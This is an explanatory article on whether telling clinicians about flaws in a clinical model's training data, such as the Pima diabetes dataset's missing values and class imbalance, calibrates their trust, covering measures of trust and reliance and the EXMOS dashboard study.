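# Disclosing data-quality problems to clinicians: calibrated trust or only more confidence?

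## What calibrated trust means when a model's data are flawed

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital records to estimate, for example, her chance of developing diabetes or of dying in intensive care. Many of these models are built with machine learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns associated with the outcome in past patients' records (the training data) and applies them to new patients. Hospitals do not keep these records to train models. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) point out in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* that the records may be biased, mistaken or incomplete, and that a model trained on them picks up their faults.

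Some developers now disclose these faults to the clinicians who use the model, hoping they will follow it where it performs well and rely on their own judgement where it does not. Disclosure could have that effect, but it could also lead clinicians to reject the model altogether, or to assume that developers who are honest about its faults must have made a sound product.

### How flawed records lead to wrong predictions

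One small, widely used dataset has most of the usual flaws. The US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases compiled it from a study of the Pima, an Indigenous people of Arizona with a high rate of diabetes. It covers 768 women aged 21 or over and, according to *Medical-informed machine learning*, records whether each was diagnosed with diabetes within five years.

In this dataset a zero often stands for a missing measurement. *Accurate Diabetes Risk Stratification Using Machine Learning* counts 374 women with an insulin level of zero, 35 with a blood pressure of zero and five with a glucose level of zero, which nobody could survive. An algorithm given the uncorrected file treats all of these as very low readings. The average insulin level is then about half the true average for the 394 women who were tested. If a new patient has had no insulin test and the clinic's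 software enters a zero, the model scores her like the untested women in Arizona, whatever their reasons for going untested. If the software enters a typical value instead, the input has a different meaning from the one it had in training.

Such a mismatch can do a lot of damage without anyone noticing. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of deaths in intensive care, reports that its own software had filled gaps one way in training and another way in use. The slip changed the model's AUROC on one outside database by 0.13, and no error message appeared. (AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk: 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

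A missing value can also be informative. In *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, a review of 120 publications on data quality, Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024) give the example of a missing cholesterol value. The doctor may have seen no need for the test, which would hint at a low risk of heart disease.

Outliers are values far from the rest. Some are errors, like the patient aged over 150 whom Schwabe and colleagues mention, and some belong to real people with rare conditions. A developer who deletes every outlier removes the rare patients along with the errors, so the model learns nothing about those patients. Skew, a related problem, means that values bunch at one end and trail off at the other. *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning* (2021) found age strongly skewed in the Pima data, so predictions for the less common ages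 rest on data from few women.

Another problem is class imbalance, meaning that one outcome is much more common than the other. The Pima data contain 500 women without diabetes and 268 with it. A model that always predicted "no diabetes" would be right for 65% of the women but would miss every case of diabetes.

The data also cover a narrow population, with no men, nobody under 21 and members of only one ethnic group. The same patterns may or may not hold for a 60-year-old man in Rotterdam, and the dataset can't show which. Even for the original population, the patterns can fit less well over time, which data scientists call drift. Schwabe and colleagues give the example of a population whose median age shifts over the decades.

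Markus and colleagues note that the same dataset can be of high quality for one purpose and low quality for another. The Pima data may serve a 30-year-old Pima woman with a full set of tests quite well and the man in Rotterdam badly. Flaws in data seldom make a model equally bad for everybody, which is the reason to tell clinicians about them.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The vocabulary comes from research on autopilots, ships and factory controls. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, what she does with the system's advice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes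 that people sometimes must rely on a system they do not much trust.

Some philosophers reject the word "trust" for algorithms altogether. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* reports their argument that we trust a colleague but only rely on a bridge, because only the colleague has made a commitment that she could betray. The same paper offers the reply that a person can be said to trust an algorithm when she relies on it and relaxes her checks on it. That definition is enough for the experiments on data disclosure.

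Trustworthiness here means how well the model performs for the patients at hand, whatever anyone thinks of it. Trust is calibrated when it matches the model's trustworthiness. Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust separates good performance from bad. A clinician whose trust has poor resolution trusts a model that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is whether her trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole.

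Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, also consider where trust comes from, and call it warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a doctor trusts an accurate model because its screen looks professional, her level of trust happens to be right, but it wouldn't change if the model got worse. To test whether trust is warranted, the paper proposes measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again.

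Higher trust is therefore not in itself a success. Suppose a model is right for 90% of the patients whom its training data cover well and for 50% of the others, while a clinician working alone is right for 75% of patients in both groups. The table gives the number of correct decisions per 100 patients in two clinics.

| What the clinician does | Clinic with 80 well-covered patients | Clinic with 40 well-covered patients |
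|---|---|---|
| Follows the model for everyone | 82 | 66 |
| Ignores the model | 75 | 75 |
| Follows it only for well-covered patients | 87 | 81 |

In the first clinic, always following the model works better than always ignoring it, and a study that measured only trust and overall accuracy might call that a success. In the second clinic, always following the model leaves patients worse off than having no model. Researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean avoiding both overreliance (following wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting right advice). The bottom row comes closest to this.

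Real clinicians behave in ways that make both the middle and right-hand columns realistic possibilities. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that clinicians' attitudes to AI influenced their acceptance of its advice in 10 of 11 studies, and that wrong advice tended to lower their performance. A preprint of the review concludes that clinicians with high trust in AI can perform worse than they would unaided if they receive enough wrong advice.

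The idea of a right amount of trust is open to doubt. *Between map and maze*, a review of writing on healthcare AI, found that 11 of 82 publications discuss overtrust and undertrust, and observes that these words imply a universal standard. The standard in the table is simple because every error counts the same. In practice, a missed case of diabetes may do far more harm than a needless blood test, so two sensible clinicians could rely on the same model to different degrees.

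### Telling clinicians about a dataset or about a patient

Developers could show clinicians a data-quality score, which sums up the detected problems in a single number or grade, such as the "good", "moderate" or "poor" on the dashboard that Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues built for healthcare workers in *EXMOS* (2024). They could also list the problems, for example that half the insulin values are missing or that the data include twice as many healthy women as diabetic ones. A third option is to show the data's provenance, meaning where, when, how and from whom the data were collected. Researchers call these data-centric explanations, whereas model-centric explanations show how the model works, for instance which variables weigh most. Markus and colleagues consider knowledge of data quality and collection at least as important as explainability, because it lets users understand the model's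 limitations.

Scores, lists and provenance usually describe the training data as a whole. This dataset-level disclosure is the same for every patient. Case-level disclosure signals that a particular patient's values are unusual or that the training data contain few people like her.

Calibrated trust requires a clinician to distinguish patients whose predictions are more reliable from those whose predictions are less so. A data-quality grade of "moderate" shown with every prediction can raise or lower her trust in all of them, but on its own it gives her no reason to trust the prediction for the patient in bed 4 more than the one for the patient in bed 5. A warning shown only for bed 5 does give her a reason.

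Jacovi and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how such knowledge can be useful. A model is right half the time, no better than a coin flip. The user then learns from an explanation that it does better on some kinds of cases than on others. The model has not improved, but the user can now anticipate when it will be right and has reason to trust it on those cases. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness really means access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

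Dataset-level disclosure can supply those patterns if the clinician works out for herself how they apply to her patient. For example, if she reads that the training data contain only women and her patient is a man, she discounts the prediction. To do this, she needs a concrete flaw, the relevant fact about the patient, and some idea of whether the flaw affects this prediction. A data-quality score of 62 out of 100 is not enough, because she can't relate it to a particular patient. The effect on the prediction is the hardest to judge, because a clinician can rarely tell from a description of the data how much the model relies on a given variable. Missing skin-fold measurements, for instance, matter little if the model barely uses them.

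Case-level warnings are also limited because they usually flag unusual patients rather than wrong predictions, and a model can be right about a rare patient and wrong about a typical one. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes the broader point that case-by-case signals, such as a display of the model's confidence, can help but are not enough alone.

### What clinicians say they want

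Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta between February and April 2025, most from intensive care and emergency departments. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important. Forty-five (79%) agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust, but 27 (47%) agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

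The study takes the gap between those figures as a sign that trust depends on transparency rather than on assumed reliability. The answers do not quite support that, since the two statements are about different things and a respondent could easily agree with both. The 79% also reflects clinicians' predictions about their own attitudes. The study did not give them an account of a model's data and then test whether they trusted the model's right predictions more. The respondents were volunteers from one academic centre, and only 22 had used AI in practice. Because recruitment was open, a response rate could not be calculated.

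The survey is more convincing as evidence of demand, and the 11 accompanying interviews show that the demand extends to data. An emergency physician complained of "a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs". A nurse said that you never know who entered the original information, and expected openness about it to raise trust. One intensive care physician connected a flaw in the dataset to particular patients, worrying that what holds for the majority may not hold for groups with few data.

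### Four possible results

Disclosure could raise trust in all cases. Lee and See list openness among the bases of trust between people, and the Emory nurse's remark is consistent with this. A frank account of missing values may make the developer seem more trustworthy. Explanations have had a similar effect. *MDEF-AI* reports that some types worsen calibration by generating false confidence, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found overreliance in some studies, particularly where clinicians found the explanations highly reassuring or were short of time. In the invented clinics, this is the top row of the table, where the effect is good or bad depending on which patients come in.

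Clinicians could also lose trust in the model for all patients. Another nurse at Emory said that a model "based on garbage" will harm people, and someone who believes that has little reason to ask which patients the bad data affect. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), which concerns members of the public who seek health information from chatbots, warns that lowering trust may lead people to avoid the tools entirely instead of making better decisions. A clinician who avoids a model entirely loses its help with the patients it handles well.

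Disclosure may well also have no effect on trust. Clinicians who already assume that hospital data are poor learn little from a notice confirming it, and busy ones may not read it. Lee and See cite several studies in which some people's trust hardly changed even as the automation got better or worse. A notice about a model's data probably won't change such people's trust either.

Developers hope that clinicians' trust will come to track a model's performance. The best argument for this comes from Jacovi and colleagues, who say that people can use a pattern of errors once they know it. There is also some clinical evidence that calibration is achievable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies, and lists signals of certainty, transparency and feedback on performance among the influences. But few of those influences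 are facts about training data, and the argument is much stronger for warnings about individual cases than for a grade on a whole dataset.

Studies can easily miss an improvement in calibration. If disclosure makes clinicians trust the model more for patients who are well represented in its data and less for others, their average trust may not change. A study that measures trust only once, for the system as a whole, would then record no effect.

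## How studies measure trust, understanding and reliance

Researchers can ask clinicians how much they trust a model, test what they know about it, or record what they do with its advice. These measures often give conflicting results, so a disclosure can seem to succeed on one and fail on another. Most cannot show on their own whether trust has become better calibrated.

### Trust questionnaires

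In a typical trust questionnaire, users rate statements about a system from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings. Three scales are common. The Cahour-Forzy scale, from a 2009 study of cruise control, measures whether users trust the system and find it predictable, reliable and efficient. The scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 has 12 statements about automation, five of which express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that the user is wary of it. The Trust in AI Scale, by Hoffman and colleagues, borrows from both and adds items such as whether the tool does the task better than a novice.

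Other researchers assemble their own short scales. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four items, including "The AI can be trusted to provide reliable support" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". Disclosing data problems could move ratings on those two items in opposite directions. A clinician who learns that half the insulin values are missing may think the model less reliable and its developers more honest. If her ratings go from 4 and 4 to 2 and 6, their average stays at 4 even though both ratings changed.

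Researchers usually use Cronbach's alpha to check that the items on a scale rise and fall together from person to person. Alpha is close to 1 when they do, and Schemmer and colleagues' four items scored 0.89. A high alpha suggests that the items have something in common, but people with high scores on the scale may still not follow more advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

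To see whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to collect a separate rating for each patient, because a single rating for the whole system can hide differences between patients.

### Perceived and tested understanding

Measures of perceived understanding ask users how well they think they understand. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, reviewed 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from healthcare AI. They distinguish understanding an explanation from understanding the model. Users of one tool, CORONET, rated whether a scatterplot was easy to interpret and whether they knew when and why the tool might be wrong. A clinician may read a chart of missing insulin values without difficulty and still not know how the gaps affect the predictions.

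Mental-model tests use questions with right answers. For the Pima diabetes data, a researcher might ask what share of the women had no insulin measurement (about half) or whether the data include men (they do not). Such questions mostly test whether the clinician read and remembered the screen. It would be more useful to describe two patients and ask which one the model is more likely to be wrong about, since calibrated trust depends on knowing that. The researcher can score the answer only if someone has measured the model's error rate for both kinds of patient.

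Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. But 17 of the 33 studies that measured understanding relied only on users' own ratings, and only two used questionnaires to assess users' mental models. About 30 studies measured trust, and 20 of those used closed questions such as rating scales. Most research teams wrote their own questionnaires and almost none reused questions from an earlier study, so trust scores are hard to compare across studies.

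The review counts only two studies that measured reliance, but it defines reliance narrowly, as willingness to hand control to the machine. It classes other behaviour as "explanation power". Six studies measured how much users' predictions changed after they saw an explanation, and four others measured how often users agreed with the system or how much their view of its outputs changed. So healthcare researchers do observe behaviour, but they ask about attitudes far more often.

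### Agreement, switching and the first answer

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the AI's. It overstates the AI's influence, because a clinician who agrees with the AI on 80 of 100 patients might have reached most of those answers without it. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the clinician then adopts the AI's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI's advice was right.

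Many studies therefore measure overreliance and underreliance separately, as the share of wrong advice that people follow and the share of right advice that they reject. This is better, but it can still attribute errors to the AI that people would have made anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which reviews 22 experiments, lists the eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, each of which can be right or wrong. If a clinician's first answer and the model's advice are both wrong and she keeps her answer, the usual method counts this as overreliance, even though the advice didn't change her answer.

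Schemmer and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both. They calculate two ratios:

Relative AI reliance = (cases in which the person was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched to the right answer) ÷ (all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was right)

Relative self-reliance = (cases in which the person was right, the advice was wrong and the person kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong)

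Suppose a clinician is initially wrong about 20 patients for whom the model is right, and she switches to the model's answer for 12 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. She is initially right about another 10 patients for whom the model is wrong, and she keeps her answer for 7 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 70%. A clinician who always switched to the model's answer would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who never switched would score the reverse, so either ratio alone would make one of them look perfect.

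Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios with 199 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the advice was wrong by design. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw which words had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 39% with these explanations and 30% without them, while relative self-reliance was 69% with them and 72% without. The fall in self-reliance was not statistically significant, which Schemmer and colleagues interpret as a sign that people had not simply become more compliant. That may be right, but the rise in AI reliance was borderline (p = 0.05). Average trust was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a study that used only the questionnaire would have reported no effect.

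In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people corrected more of their own mistakes with explanations that included examples than with explanations based on features alone (higher relative AI reliance). They also abandoned more of their own right answers than they did with no explanation (lower relative self-reliance). They seemed more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right.

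Both ratios require people to answer before they see the advice, as participants did in 20 of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. On a ward, clinicians may see the prediction before they have formed a view. The order can affect performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, the scoping review of 45 clinician studies, includes one in which clinicians performed better when they saw the advice first. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited lay people, so the best-developed measures of reliance have rarely been used with clinicians.

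### One hundred patients

Averages can hide differences between patients with good and poor records. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, a model gives correct advice for 63 of the 70 with good records and 18 of the 30 with poor records. Overall, its advice is correct for 81 patients and wrong for 19.

A clinician starts by following 75% of the advice, both for patients with good records and for patients with poor ones. After the developers disclose the problems with the data, she does one of three things: (a) follows 85% in both groups, (b) follows 60% in both, or (c) follows 90% for good records and 50% for poor ones. Within each group, she cannot tell right advice from wrong. The figures include fractions because they are averages over many such sets of patients.

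| | Right advice followed (of 81) | Wrong advice followed (of 19) | All advice followed | Right advice followed plus wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before disclosure | 60.75 | 14.25 | 75 | 65.5 |
| (a) 85% in both groups | 68.85 | 16.15 | 85 | 71.7 |
| (b) 60% in both groups | 48.6 | 11.4 | 60 | 56.2 |
| (c) 90% and 50% | 65.7 | 12.3 | 78 | 72.4 |

Only in (c) has her reliance become better calibrated, because she follows more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice. Her average reliance has moved only from 75% to 78%, which a small study would probably report as no change. If she had followed 87% of the correct advice and 47% of the wrong advice, the average would have stayed at 75%. In (a) the average rises by ten points, although she is no better at distinguishing reliable predictions from unreliable ones and follows more wrong advice.

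The last column, a common score for appropriate reliance, is also misleading. It rises almost as much in (a) as in (c) because the model is right more often than wrong, so anyone who follows it more often scores higher. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows this in real data. Adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell the two apart.

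A study can avoid the trap by reporting separately how often people follow right and wrong advice, and checking whether the gap between the two rates has grown. The gap is zero before disclosure and in (a) and (b). In (c) it is about 16 points, since the clinician follows 81% of right advice and 65% of wrong advice. She still follows so much wrong advice because seven of the 19 wrong predictions concern patients with good records, where the disclosure gave her no reason to doubt the prediction. She also now rejects half of the 18 right predictions for patients with poor records. Knowing which records are poor helps her only to the extent that predictions from poor records are more likely to be wrong.

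Whether (c) is good for patients depends on what she does when she does not follow the model. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers often conflate how people rely on AI with how good their decisions are. If she decides for herself in those cases and is right 75% of the time, as in the two clinics described earlier, she makes 79.5 correct decisions before disclosure, 80.1 in (a), 78.6 in (b) and 82.2 in (c). Following the model for every patient would give 81, so only (c) beats the model alone.

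*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two problems in how people rely on AI. People can follow an AI too often or too seldom, which causes reliance loss, or they can follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases, which causes discrimination loss. The framework calculates these losses by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and with another who must follow the AI exactly as often as they do.

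In the example, an ideal clinician who knew only which records were good would follow the model for those 70 patients and decide for herself about the other 30. She would be right about 85.5 patients, six more than the real clinician before disclosure. If she had to follow the model for 75 patients, she would choose the 70 with good records and five others, and would be right about 84.75. So only 0.75 of the six lost patients come from following the model too often, and 5.25 come from following it for the wrong people. In (c) the discrimination loss falls to 2.1. (This is a simplification: Guo and colleagues define reliance only over cases in which the person and the AI disagree.)

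They also object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right in each case. A clinician who follows a prediction with a 95% chance of being right has made a sensible choice even if the prediction turns out to be wrong, but under the usual measure her choice would count as overreliance. This is a serious objection for data disclosure, because the benefit disclosure can offer her is a better idea of the odds.

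### The distance between trust and accuracy

Another approach is to compare a user's estimate of the model's accuracy with its actual accuracy. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) made a similar comparison for people's estimates of their own performance. Participants estimated how many answers they had got right, and the "degree of miscalibration" was the absolute difference between that estimate and the true number. Keeping the sign would show whether they overrated or underrated themselves.

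A clinician could estimate how many of 100 predictions by a model are right. An ordinary trust rating is harder to compare with the model's accuracy, because a rating of 5 out of 7 does not mean that she expects the model to be right 71% of the time. Lay users in one study of a skin-cancer model barely distinguished between trusting the model and thinking it accurate, but a clinician who is responsible for the outcome may well distinguish the two. She might expect the model to be right 90% of the time and still not want to depend on it for a decision about surgery.

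A single estimate also doesn't measure resolution. The model in the example is right for 81% of all patients, so a clinician who estimates 81% is perfectly calibrated by this measure. Yet she underrates the model by nine points for patients with good records and overrates it by 21 points for the rest. To measure whether clinicians' trust reflects data quality, researchers need to compare estimated and true accuracy within each group.

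### What studies of clinicians have found

Few clinician studies collect enough data to show whether disclosure calibrates trust or only raises confidence. Of the 45 studies in the scoping review, 33 measured performance with AI, 20 measured attitudes, and 18 measured actions such as agreeing with the AI or switching answers. Only five measured all three. Thirteen reported results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

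The studies that did separate them are somewhat encouraging. In two, clinicians agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, and in another, wrong advice lowered their trust. Explanations had mixed effects. Two studies found that they lowered trust or understanding when the advice was wrong, as calibration requires, but three found that they harmed performance more when the AI was wrong. The review concludes that individual clinicians often could not reliably tell right recommendations from wrong ones. It recommends that researchers aim for appropriate trust rather than higher trust.

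*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), a more recent experiment, measured trust and behaviour for every case. It recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians from an online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, each with an AI recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. They learned whether it was right only after giving these responses. The trust score was the average of the three ratings, so it includes some intended reliance as well as attitude.

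Trust was about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones. Participants still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%), compared with 568 of the 680 right ones (84%). The study concludes that people will not necessarily reject bad advice just because they trust it less. That is a fair warning, but participants also distinguished considerably between right and wrong advice. The gap between the two acceptance rates was twice as large as in (c), and participants made the correct choice 66% of the time, whereas accepting everything would have given 48%.

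Some of these numbers depend on how the researchers treated missing data. Half the participants had 45 seconds per case, and 50 of their choices went unrecorded and were counted as rejections. Leaving these out lowers the share of right advice rejected from 16% to 13% and slightly raises the share of wrong advice accepted, to 52%. The right and wrong recommendations also belonged to different cases, so part of the difference in trust may come from the cases themselves. The pilot shows that clinicians can partly detect bad advice from its content. It did not test the separate skill of using a warning about data, because participants had no information about the AI's training data.

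Right and wrong are less clear-cut when the advice is a number. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images. They did so first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well, which showed similar parts of images from the training data. The study measured how far the advice moved them by the weight of advice:

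Weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 140 days, the model's estimate is 160 and she settles on 150, the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she kept her first estimate and 1 if she adopted the model's.

Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than her own first estimate, and did not when it was further away. Moving towards a worse estimate counted as overreliance, and failing to move towards a better one counted as underreliance. This method avoids drawing an arbitrary line between right and wrong answers, but it is crude because a shift of one day counts as much as adopting the model's estimate outright.

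The model's estimates cut the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations cut it to 14.3 days, raised appropriate reliance from 65.8% to 69.2%, and lowered agreement with "I trust the algorithm" from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, but none of these three changes was statistically significant. Participants also differed widely. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

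### What a non-significant result means

The explanations may have improved appropriate reliance, but the 3.4-point difference could also be due to chance. If the explanations had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about three times in ten (p = 0.3). The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 4-point fall to a 10-point rise, and a 10-point rise would matter a great deal in practice.

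The sonographer study had only ten participants. If the true improvement were 3.4 points, a comparison of two separate groups of ten would find it statistically significant only about one time in six. Researchers would need about 75 people in each group to find it four times in five. The same ten people took part throughout the study, but it used a test meant for separate groups. A test that compared each participant with themselves could have made better use of the data.

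Small samples are common in this field. In the review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those 21 acknowledged the sample size as a limitation. Caution about sample size also applies to larger studies, including the diabetes dashboard experiment EXMOS and its null result on trust.

Changes in calibration are harder to detect than changes in average trust. Researchers have to compare two effects, such as how disclosure changes trust when patients' records are good and how it changes trust when they are poor. If the records divide evenly between the two groups and the observations are independent, detecting a difference between those effects takes about four times as many observations as detecting an average effect of the same size. To show that disclosure makes no practical difference, researchers would have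 to define in advance a range of changes too small to matter, and collect enough data for the whole confidence interval to fall within it.

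## The EXMOS study: showing healthcare workers the flaws in diabetes data

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested whether healthcare workers trust and understand a diabetes model better when they can see what is wrong with its training data. Their system, EXMOS (from "explanatory model steering"), also let users clean up the data and retrain the model. The researchers ran an experiment with 70 healthcare workers and interviewed 30 others. The experiment showed no measurable difference in trust, although most interviewees thought openness about data problems mattered for trust.

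### An earlier dashboard for individual patients

EXMOS followed a dashboard that showed nurses and physicians one patient at a time, described in *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*. Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues (2023) trained a model on records from five Slovenian primary care institutions and displayed each patient's predicted risk of diabetes. One chart listed the factors that most influenced the prediction. Other displays, which the researchers classed as data-centric, showed the patient's own values, compared them with other patients' values, or tracked the patient's risk over time. The researchers interviewed 11 healthcare professionals about a mock-up, then surveyed 45 professionals and 51 people with diabetes about a working version.

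Participants said whether they would trust each display always, sometimes, rarely or never. Of the 45 professionals, 31 would always trust the comparison with other patients, a data-centric display, and 29 would always trust the chart of important factors. The display of risk over time, also data-centric, had the fewest who would always trust it (23). Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues took the results as a sign that data-centric explanations are more trustworthy than charts of important factors, but the professionals' answers give this little support.

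That dashboard showed people what was in the data without pointing out any faults. One interviewee trusted the risk score because it was "evidence-based", meaning that it came from patient data. Someone who reasons like this might reconsider on learning that half the values for one variable are missing, which is the kind of fault EXMOS disclosed.

### The model and the three dashboards

EXMOS uses the Pima data on 768 women, with eight predictors: number of pregnancies, glucose, blood pressure, skin-fold thickness, insulin, body mass index, age and a score for family history of diabetes. Bhattacharya and colleagues chose the dataset for its flaws, hoping that healthcare workers would recognise and correct them. The impossible zeros affect skin-fold thickness and body mass index as well as insulin, blood pressure and glucose. *Accurate Diabetes Risk Stratification Using Machine Learning* counts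 227 women with a skin-fold thickness of zero, and *Medical-informed machine learning* lists body mass index as missing for 1.43% of the women (11 of them).

The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts patients through a series of questions, such as whether their glucose is above a certain level. The forest correctly classified 84% of its training records and 80% of the records held out for testing. Always predicting "no diabetes" would have been correct 65% of the time.

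Participants used one of three dashboards.

| Display | What it showed | Data-centric | Model-centric | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key insights | Percentages of extreme or otherwise suspicious values | Yes | No | Yes |
| Data density distribution | How the values of each predictor were spread, with averages and extremes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Data quality | An overall grade for the dataset | Yes | No | Yes |
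| Top decision rules | Typical conditions for predicting diabetes or no diabetes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Important risk factors | How much each predictor influenced the model | No | Yes | Yes |

All three also showed the model's accuracy, the number of training records and any change since the last version. They described the model and its data as a whole, and none showed a prediction for an individual patient.

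Every participant also had two screens for changing the training data. On the manual screen they could drop a predictor or set limits on its values, for example to exclude women with a blood pressure of zero. On the automated screen they selected problems, such as outliers or class imbalance, and the software corrected them. For each problem, this screen showed a description, the estimated effect on data quality and an explanation of how the problem could affect the model.

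The model-centric group could therefore read about the data's flaws too. Their mouse pointers were over the automated screen for an average of 381 seconds, compared with 609 for the data-centric group, but six minutes is long enough to learn that the data have problems. The experiment in effect compared dashboards that showed those problems on the main page with one that showed them only on another screen.

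### What the data-quality score measures

The software calculates the data-quality score from problems such as outliers, redundant records, predictors that largely duplicate each other, class imbalance, drift and skew, and it weights them all equally. A score above 80 is "good", 50 to 80 is "moderate" and below 50 is "poor".

Suppose each of these six problems gets a mark out of 100 and the score is their average. A dataset with 90 for outliers, 100 for redundancy, 80 for duplicate predictors, 54 for balance, 100 for drift and 60 for skew would score 80.7, a grade of good. If the mark for skew fell to 50, the score would fall to 79 and the grade to moderate.

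The score's calculation does not involve predictions, so a score of 81 does not mean that a prediction has an 81% chance of being right. If someone shuffled the diagnoses in the Pima file, so that each woman had another woman's result, the model would become useless. Yet the score would hardly change, because the file would still contain the same outliers, skew and numbers of women with and without diabetes.

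Correcting skew can also raise the score with almost no effect on the model. A common correction is to replace each value with its logarithm, which shortens the long tail. A random forest would still make almost exactly the same predictions, because its trees depend on the order of the values, which logarithms preserve. Because the score gives every problem equal weight, it doesn't distinguish harmless flaws from harmful ones.

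The published list of problems is open-ended, but it does not include missing values, the most obvious flaw in the Pima data, or narrow coverage. A dataset of Pima women with no outliers, duplicates or skew could score close to 100, and the model could still do badly for the male patients of a nurse in Maribor.

Even a good measure of data quality could not supply a single probability for every clinic, because the chance that a positive result is right depends on how common the disease is. Rogers, McCall and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians*, describe a test that detects 90% of people who have a disease and correctly clears 80% of those who do not. If 400 of 1,000 people have the disease, the test finds 360 of them and raises 120 false alarms, so a positive result is right 75% of the time. If only 100 have it, the test finds 90 and raises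 180 false alarms, so a positive result is right 33% of the time.

The same would apply to a model with those error rates, even though its training data and data-quality score would be identical in both places. About 35% of the women in the Pima data had diabetes, far more than in most populations. Rogers and colleagues found that some papers on models built from Pima data overlook this.

A user could easily mistake the grade for a measure of confidence in the predictions. Bhattacharya and colleagues based its design partly on earlier displays of uncertainty, including the 2023 dashboard, where the labels "high", "moderate" and "low" referred to a patient's predicted risk. In EXMOS, the labels "good", "moderate" and "poor" refer to the dataset, and the dashboard also displays an accuracy figure of 80%. It is unknown whether participants made this mistake, because none of the comprehension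 questions covered the meaning of the data-quality grade.

### Seventy people and one trust score each

Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 92 volunteers through the University of Maribor's health science faculty. They were nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees who had cared for people with diabetes. The researchers excluded 22 who had not answered every question or finished the tasks, leaving 70, with 25 in the data-centric group, 27 in the model-centric group and 18 in the hybrid group. Sixty-three of the 70 were under 30.

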